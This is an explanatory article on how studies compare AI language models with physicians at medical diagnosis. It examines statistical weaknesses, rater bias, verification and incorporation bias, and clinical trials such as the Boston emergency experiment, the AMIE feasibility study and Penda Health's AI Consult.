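The last interval just includes zero (P = 0.055), so the paper's abstract is too strong in claiming that o1-preview outperformed doctors "in all experiments". But the result doesn't show that the model and the doctors were equally good, since most of the interval favors the model and a lead of 40 points fits the data as well as no lead.

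The intervals are wide because o1-preview gave one answer to each of six cases. Adding more doctors would barely narrow them. The comparison with GPT-4 uses 18 older answers and the comparison with doctors uses 119, yet the second interval is only about 12% narrower. Sixty vignettes would have narrowed the intervals far more, but the vignettes are valuable because they are unpublished, and only a few exist.

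Historical controls have a further weakness that a confidence interval doesn't measure. Different raters marked the new answers, perhaps by a different standard. The two physicians who scored o1-preview agreed only moderately (kappa 0.42), so such differences were clearly possible. The new raters could easily check for this by marking a sample of the old doctors' answers, mixed in with the model's, without knowing which is which. If they gave the doctors 80% where the earlier raters gave 74%, six points of the apparent lead would come from the marking.

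Most of the "hundreds of physicians" in the paper's baseline are historical controls, whose answers were collected for earlier studies. The largest group consists of 553 residents, attending physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who estimated the probability of disease in five primary care cases for a study published in 2021. The main exception among the paper's comparisons on diagnosis is the emergency department experiment, in which two attending physicians assessed the same patients as the model.

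The same few doctors can serve as the physician baseline in several papers. The 20 internists in the AMIE study were also the baseline for o1-preview on 101 conferences. Buckley and colleagues compared o3's scores of 60% and 84% with the same internists' scores with search, 24% and 45%. Because the three papers share this baseline, their reports of a lead over doctors are not independent confirmations. If these 20 internists were unusually weak or hurried, all three models look better than they should.

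### Marking, case selection and products under test

A comparison can also go wrong when the model and the doctors answer in the same study but raters mark their answers separately. Suppose one rater marks the model's answers and another marks the doctors', and 10% of the answers on each side are borderline, such as "cardiac amyloidosis" without the type. If the first rater accepts all of these and the second rejects them, the model gains a ten-point lead from the marking alone. McDuff and colleagues avoided this by having one specialist mark all five lists for each case without knowing their sources. Because only one specialist saw each case, they could not measure agreement between raters, but a strict specialist would have been strict with all five lists.

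Doctors should not choose which cases they answer. Suppose they solve 80% of 50 easy cases and 40% of 50 hard ones, for an average of 60%. If they skip half of the hard cases, their average rises to 67%, and an equally able model that answers all 100 appears seven points worse. In SDBench, each doctor received the cases in a random order, so stopping early didn't favor the easy ones. When doctors answer different numbers of cases, researchers should compare the model and the doctors case by case instead of comparing overall averages.

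In the comparison of Doctorina with eight physicians on 150 invented Polish cases, only one or two physicians had seen each of the eight cases that every AI system missed. That is too few for a reliable baseline on any single case. An average over all 150 cases can still be fair if the researchers assign cases to physicians at random. But with one answer per case, nobody can tell whether a miss means the case was hard or the physician had a gap in their knowledge. The results are therefore of little use for finding the kinds of patients Doctorina diagnoses better or worse than a doctor.

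Doctorina's developers ran that study themselves, as Google did with AMIE and Microsoft with its diagnostic system. A company that tests its own product chooses the cases, the doctors, what the doctors may look up and which ratio to announce. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, and Microsoft itself lowered its ratio from four to 2.3 in a second version that let doctors use their books. But each of these choices can change the result by more than the difference between two good models. Outsiders would have to recruit their own doctors to check the doctors' scores.

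## Patient records and trials in clinics

If the breathless man went to an emergency department, the triage nurse might write "74M, SOB 2 months, worse on stairs, ex-smoker, sats 94%", meaning he is short of breath and his blood oxygen is slightly low. The nurse doesn't know about the amyloidosis and isn't writing for students, so a test that uses such notes avoids the hindsight of a case report. A trial in a clinic can also show whether a model's advice changed anything for the patient.

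### The emergency experiment in Boston

For their emergency department experiment, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. They stopped each record at three points: triage, the emergency physician's assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each listed up to five diagnoses using the text available by then. Two other attending physicians rated the lists without knowing who or what had written them. A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

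| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | o1's lead over Physician 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% | 9 patients |
| Emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% | 8 patients |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 2 patients |

The paper reports significant differences at the first two points but not at admission. One possible reason is that diagnosing from a short triage note depends on recalling many causes of a few symptoms, which suits a language model. Another is that by admission the notes contain the emergency physician's own suspicion, which any reader can copy. Researchers could separate these explanations by scoring the emergency physician's working diagnosis on the same scale. If it was already right for 75% of the patients, most of the 81.6% would come from reading that diagnosis in the notes.

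Two doctors are also a small sample. Physician 1 beat Physician 2 by 5 to 9 points, so a third doctor could plausibly have matched o1. Both were specialists in internal medicine, whereas emergency physicians and nurses make the decisions at triage. The experiment is good evidence that o1 wrote better early lists than these two doctors, but weaker evidence that it would do better than emergency physicians in general.

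The two raters gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists (54%), with a kappa of 0.51. This must be a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement. Two raters who use five possible scores in the same proportions agree by chance at least 20% of the time, so unweighted kappa could be at most (0.54 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.43. Inconsistent scoring affects all four sources of lists, so it more likely hid a difference between them than created one.

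Blinding held for the large majority of lists. One rater answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and named the right source for 15.2%, which is about 138 correct guesses out of about 149, far more than chance would produce. The other rater guessed on only 5.6% of the lists and was right about half the time. Favoritism is therefore unlikely to explain the whole of the 12-point lead.

Outside experts praised the method but questioned how far the result generalizes. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that the evaluation was "exemplary", but that success on Boston cases reveals little about how a model would handle a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Faisal, who leads a project to build a British and European medical model, concludes that the UK needs its own models. But his objection supports only the smaller step of having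 British hospitals repeat the test on their own records, whoever built the model. His complaint that the cases "were curated for teaching" applies to the paper's other experiments but not to these 76 patients. Gustavo Carneiro added that such results measure the quality of a system's reasoning, not its safety.

The experiment also leaves out people who go straight home from the emergency department, as most visitors do, because all 76 patients have a record at admission. Like a collection of case reports, the sample can't show how often a model suspects serious disease in people who don't have it.

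### What a record fixes and what it leaves

Hospital notes are private, so a model is unlikely to have been trained on them. They cover the diseases that bring people to a hospital, and they still contain distracting details. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* describes a patient with a clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drug was failing. The model picked out a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, and correctly suggested that it had inflamed the patient's heart. A teaching case would probably have made the lupus more prominent. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubts that the model would have done as well with notes from a month-long hospital stay, which contain far more information.

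But a record contains only what staff thought worth writing down, and they write with a diagnosis in mind. If the breathless man's doctor has noted "?amyloid, refer to cardiology", the model can repeat the doctor's suspicion instead of working out the diagnosis from the findings.

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, show how much work it takes to remove such hints. They used 2,400 emergency patients from the MIMIC-IV database who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis. They dropped every patient whose history named the disease. They kept only the "findings" section of each radiology report, because the conclusions often gave the radiologist's diagnosis, and they blanked out any remaining mention of the disease.

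Even so, 791 of the 957 radiology reports for appendicitis stated that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or full of fluid. These findings are legitimate evidence, but they are someone else's interpretation of the scan. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which used 15 cases from an older version of the database, warns that cleaned discharge summaries "may still contain nuanced information that could make the diagnosis obvious".

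The diagnosis at discharge can also be wrong. If it is wrong for 10% of patients, a perfect diagnostician would score 90%, while a model that reproduced the hospital's mistakes would score 100%. Scoring against records therefore marks a model down for correct diagnoses that the doctors missed, even though catching those is one of the main reasons to want a second opinion.

### What changed after 2024

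The models that Hager and colleagues tested diagnosed patients less accurately than doctors did. On 80 patients with all the information supplied, hospital doctors in training in Germany averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models averaged 16 to 25 points below the doctors. On the full set of patients, the best general model's accuracy fell from 67.8% with everything supplied to 54.9% when it had to request examinations and tests itself. Llama 2 Chat recognized only 26.5% of low laboratory results as low, although the prompt gave the normal range.

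All the models were based on Meta's Llama 2, because the database's rules at the time barred researchers from sending its records to OpenAI or Google. The results were a fair warning about the models a hospital could then run on its own computers, but they are out of date for the field as a whole. MIRA, which ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, later beat doctors on records from the same database. This is a clear improvement, but its size is uncertain because the diseases and doctors differed.

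Tests of newer models still use patients from the same hospital. MIMIC-IV holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied the 76 emergency patients. Much of the best-known evidence from patient records therefore reflects one hospital's patients, tests and note-writing habits.

### Diseases that nobody tested for

Hager and colleagues also excluded patients who had no laboratory tests or no abdominal imaging. This made the cases complete enough to use, but it can cause verification bias. That bias arises when a study counts only patients who had a confirming test and doctors chose whom to test partly by how obvious the disease looked.

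Suppose 200 patients have amyloidosis, half with obvious signs and half with few. Doctors order the confirming scan for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. The model would recognize the disease in 90% of the first group and 20% of the second.

| | Obvious signs | Few signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with amyloidosis | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Patients the model would recognize | 90 | 20 | 110 (55%) |
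| Patients who get the scan | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Scanned patients the model would recognize | 81 | 2 | 83 (83%) |

The hospital's records contain 100 confirmed cases of amyloidosis, and the model gets 83 of them right. Its success rate across all 200 patients with the disease is 55%, because it recognizes fewer of the 100 whom doctors gave another diagnosis, such as heart disease from high blood pressure. If the model names amyloidosis for one of these patients, the study counts the correct answer as an error. The selection of confirmed cases also raises the scores of doctors in the comparison, so it inflates absolute accuracy more than it distorts a ranking.

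Testing every patient would remove the bias but is rarely affordable. Researchers can instead test a random sample of the patients nobody suspected of having the disease, or follow all patients long enough for missed disease to become apparent.

### AMIE before the appointment

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) note in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* that evaluations of language models are typically retrospective, meaning that they use finished cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It tested Google's AMIE in a primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess. Brodeur also led the *Science* study.

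Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent appointments first described their complaints to AMIE by text chat. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it. AMIE then suggested possible diagnoses, and the patient's own clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the charts and settled on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who attended their appointments.

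AMIE ranked that diagnosis first for 55 patients (56%), in the top three for 73 (about 75%) and in the top seven for 88 (90%). These are good results for a system that could not examine patients or read their records. The supervising physicians did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients, mental health complaints and people without a laptop or desktop computer.

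The design is open to incorporation bias, which occurs when the result of the test under evaluation helps determine the reference diagnosis. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the chart mostly recorded the judgment of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list. For example, AMIE might suggest acid reflux for a patient whose cough comes from asthma. If the clinician agrees and writes "reflux", the cough fades, and the internists accept the diagnosis, AMIE's wrong suggestion is scored as correct. Blinding the internists does not prevent this, because AMIE has already influenced the chart they review.

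The effect could be real but is hard to measure. In 57% of their surveys, clinicians who had read the transcript said it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE also tended to be more accurate for the 52 patients without a confirming test than for the other 46, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and untested complaints may be easier to diagnose. If AMIE's list had led clinicians to a wrong diagnosis for five of the 52, its true overall accuracy would be 85% instead of 90%. Asking clinicians to record their own diagnosis before opening the transcript would largely solve the problem.

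Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's differentials and the clinicians' (P = 0.6). The clinicians had the transcript and might have done worse without it, so the result doesn't show how AMIE compares with unaided clinicians. They could also examine patients and consult their records, so the two sides had different information. The evaluators guessed who had written each differential in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. About 70% of their guesses were therefore correct, so the blinding was weaker than the paper's "only 59%" suggests.

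The evaluators rated the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment as more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's. The researchers designed the study to test feasibility and safety, and it succeeded on both. It had no comparison group of patients who skipped AMIE, so it can't show whether the conversation led to better care.

### Certified software that saved time

Two reports from September 2026 examine doctors using a model, rather than a model working alone. The first is a preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues on the ALLIANCE trial, which tested Prof. Valmed, a large language model certified in Europe as a medical product. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot* describes it as "retrieval augmented", meaning that it looks up documents before it answers.

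The trial recruited 82 physicians from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them specialists in rheumatology. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026), each physician diagnosed three patients from published case reports, so this was a randomized trial of doctors but not a trial in a clinic. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to the registry entry on Syfrah. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results before and after each group consulted its tools:

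| | Right first diagnosis before | Right first diagnosis after | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| With conventional resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

The percentages are consistent with 42 doctors in the first group and 40 in the second, in which case each group had 28 right answers before and 42 after. The difference of 1.7 points has a margin of error of about 12 points, and more after accounting for everyone answering the same three cases. The trial is good evidence of faster work, but it could easily have missed a useful gain in accuracy.

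Prof. Valmed gave the doctors no advantage because it was no more accurate than a search engine on these cases. When run alone, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of attempts, the same rate as the doctors who used it. The study covered only three rare diseases, too few to show how accurate the software is on others. The doctors' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy, and the researchers found signs of over-reliance. In a clinic, saving two minutes would not justify skipping a test that might have corrected the diagnosis.

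### What a small average gain means

The meta-analysis *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) originally pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians. The updated version covers 42 studies up to June 2026, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). The average benefit hardly changed, with a Hedges' g of 0.20 in the first version and 0.22 in the second (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27).

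Hedges' g expresses a difference in units of the spread between results:

g = J × (m₁ − m₂) / s,

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages with and without the model, s is the standard deviation, and J is a correction for small samples that is usually close to 1. Statisticians conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, but its practical size depends on the outcome. In the vignette trial by Goh and colleagues, the doctors' rubric scores had a standard deviation of roughly 16 points, so a g of 0.22 would mean about 3.4 points. For diagnoses that are either right or wrong, a common conversion is

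ln(odds ratio) = πg / √3.

An effect size (g) of 0.22 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5, which would raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, a gain few hospitals would consider small.

The average benefit is probably a better guide to whether models help at all than to how much a model will help in a given hospital. The benefit varied widely between specialties and models, and the narrow confidence interval applies only to the average, so the result of a new study could fall well outside it. Most of the trials were preprints or took place in simulated settings, where doctors had time to consult the model and no other patients were waiting.

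### A safety net in Nairobi's clinics

The largest tests with real patients come from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to GPT-4o in the background and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it. The model therefore checks the clinician's diagnosis instead of producing its own list of possible diagnoses.

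*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Penda had randomly split the clinicians within each of 15 clinics. The study's headline count was 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which group they came from.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
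|---|---|---|
| History taking | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

Together, the two figures for diagnosis imply that errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%. That would be a large benefit, but the raters saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones. If the breathless man's clinician adds "no fever, no weight loss" after a warning, the same diagnosis looks better supported. Consistent with this, the biggest improvement was in the history. Part of the measured improvement in diagnosis may therefore reflect better documentation.

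Coaching may also explain part of the 16.0% fall in diagnostic errors. In the first month, clinicians ignored many of the warnings, and the fall was a non-significant 6.4%. Penda then gave the clinicians who had the tool personal coaching and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped from 35–40% to 20%. The 16.0% comes from this later period, so it reflects both the tool and a training program that the other group didn't receive. A clinic that installs only the software might achieve much less.

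The raters showed only fair agreement on which visits contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23). Such disagreement does not create a difference between groups when ratings are blinded, but it makes the error rates uncertain. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. The reduction in treatment errors was 12.7% in the physicians' ratings and 21.5% in ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was used as a judge model.

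When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 38% of patients answered.

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes followed within days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. It randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Experts judged which patients had treatment failure, a combination of bad outcomes within 14 days.

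Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it, according to ReachMD. As in the earlier study, blinded reviewers found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the group with the tool (summarized by epocrates). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and reports that it improved decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes.

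That wording is accurate, but the trial cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference of 0.2 points has a margin of error of about 0.6 points before allowing for clustering by clinician. The result is compatible with anything from nearly a fifth fewer failures to almost two-fifths more. Some clinicians in the control group may have used the tool in the earlier study, which ended four days before this trial began. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool gradually made fewer mistakes even before any warning appeared. If the control group included clinicians from that study who had used the tool, the comparison would understate the tool's effect on clinicians who have never used it.

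### Why a better diagnosis may not change the outcome

In the first Kenyan study, raters found diagnostic errors in about a third of the visits without the tool, but in the second study only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most errors evidently do no visible harm within two weeks. Many illnesses seen in primary care clinics get better by themselves, and different diagnoses often lead to the same treatment.

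A rough calculation shows how a trial can miss a real improvement. If the first study's estimate is right, the tool would correct about 55 diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If half of those corrections change the treatment, and one changed treatment in 20 prevents a failure within 14 days, the tool would prevent one or two failures per 1,000 patients. A trial of 9,691 people has little chance of detecting so small a difference. Even if the tool cut failures by 16%, the same proportion by which it cut diagnostic errors, a trial would need about 55,000 patients for an 80% chance of a significant result, and clustering would raise that number.

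Some benefits also arrive too late for a 14-day outcome to capture. A Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) about a child who "would have just gone home" if AI Consult had not prompted a closer look. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. We can't tell from one story how often this happens, but a two-week count of treatment failures could miss the benefit. Similarly, naming amyloidosis helps the breathless man only if his doctor orders the scan, he can get the drug, and the drug slows the disease over the following years.

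A longer differential can also do harm, because each added disease may lead to a test, and some tests have risks or find harmless abnormalities that need further investigation. Trials should therefore count tests, referrals and side effects as well as correct diagnoses. David Reich, chief clinical officer of New York's Mount Sinai Health System, told Michigan Public that the open question after the Boston experiment is how to introduce such a model "in ways that actually improve care".

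### What studies should report

STARD-AI, a 2025 guideline for reporting studies of AI's diagnostic accuracy, builds on an older checklist, STARD. STARD already has items on how researchers chose the patients, how they established the reference diagnosis, how many patients dropped out at each stage, and whether the people who set the reference diagnosis knew the test's result. STARD-AI adds items on the data, the AI system and its evaluation, and whether the system works less well for some groups of patients.

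These items help readers find the biases described above and judge how large they might be. A flow chart shows how many patients a study dropped because they had no scan, which can signal verification bias. The question about who knew the test's result can help reveal incorporation bias, but researchers can answer it too narrowly. In the AMIE study, the three internists had not seen AMIE's list, but many of the clinicians whose charts they read had. Researchers should therefore answer the question for everyone who contributed to the reference diagnosis.

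*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, considers more than diagnostic accuracy. Its supplement compares eight studies of AI and physicians, including the Boston experiment and MIRA. None of the eight followed patients whose care depended on the model's answer, and the supplement concludes that such findings "do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care". It also lists benchmarks for other parts of a doctor's work, such as completing tasks in an electronic record, revising an opinion and avoiding harm. One of these, NOHARM, uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted a specialist. The 31 models tested made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's safety correlated only moderately with its scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge.
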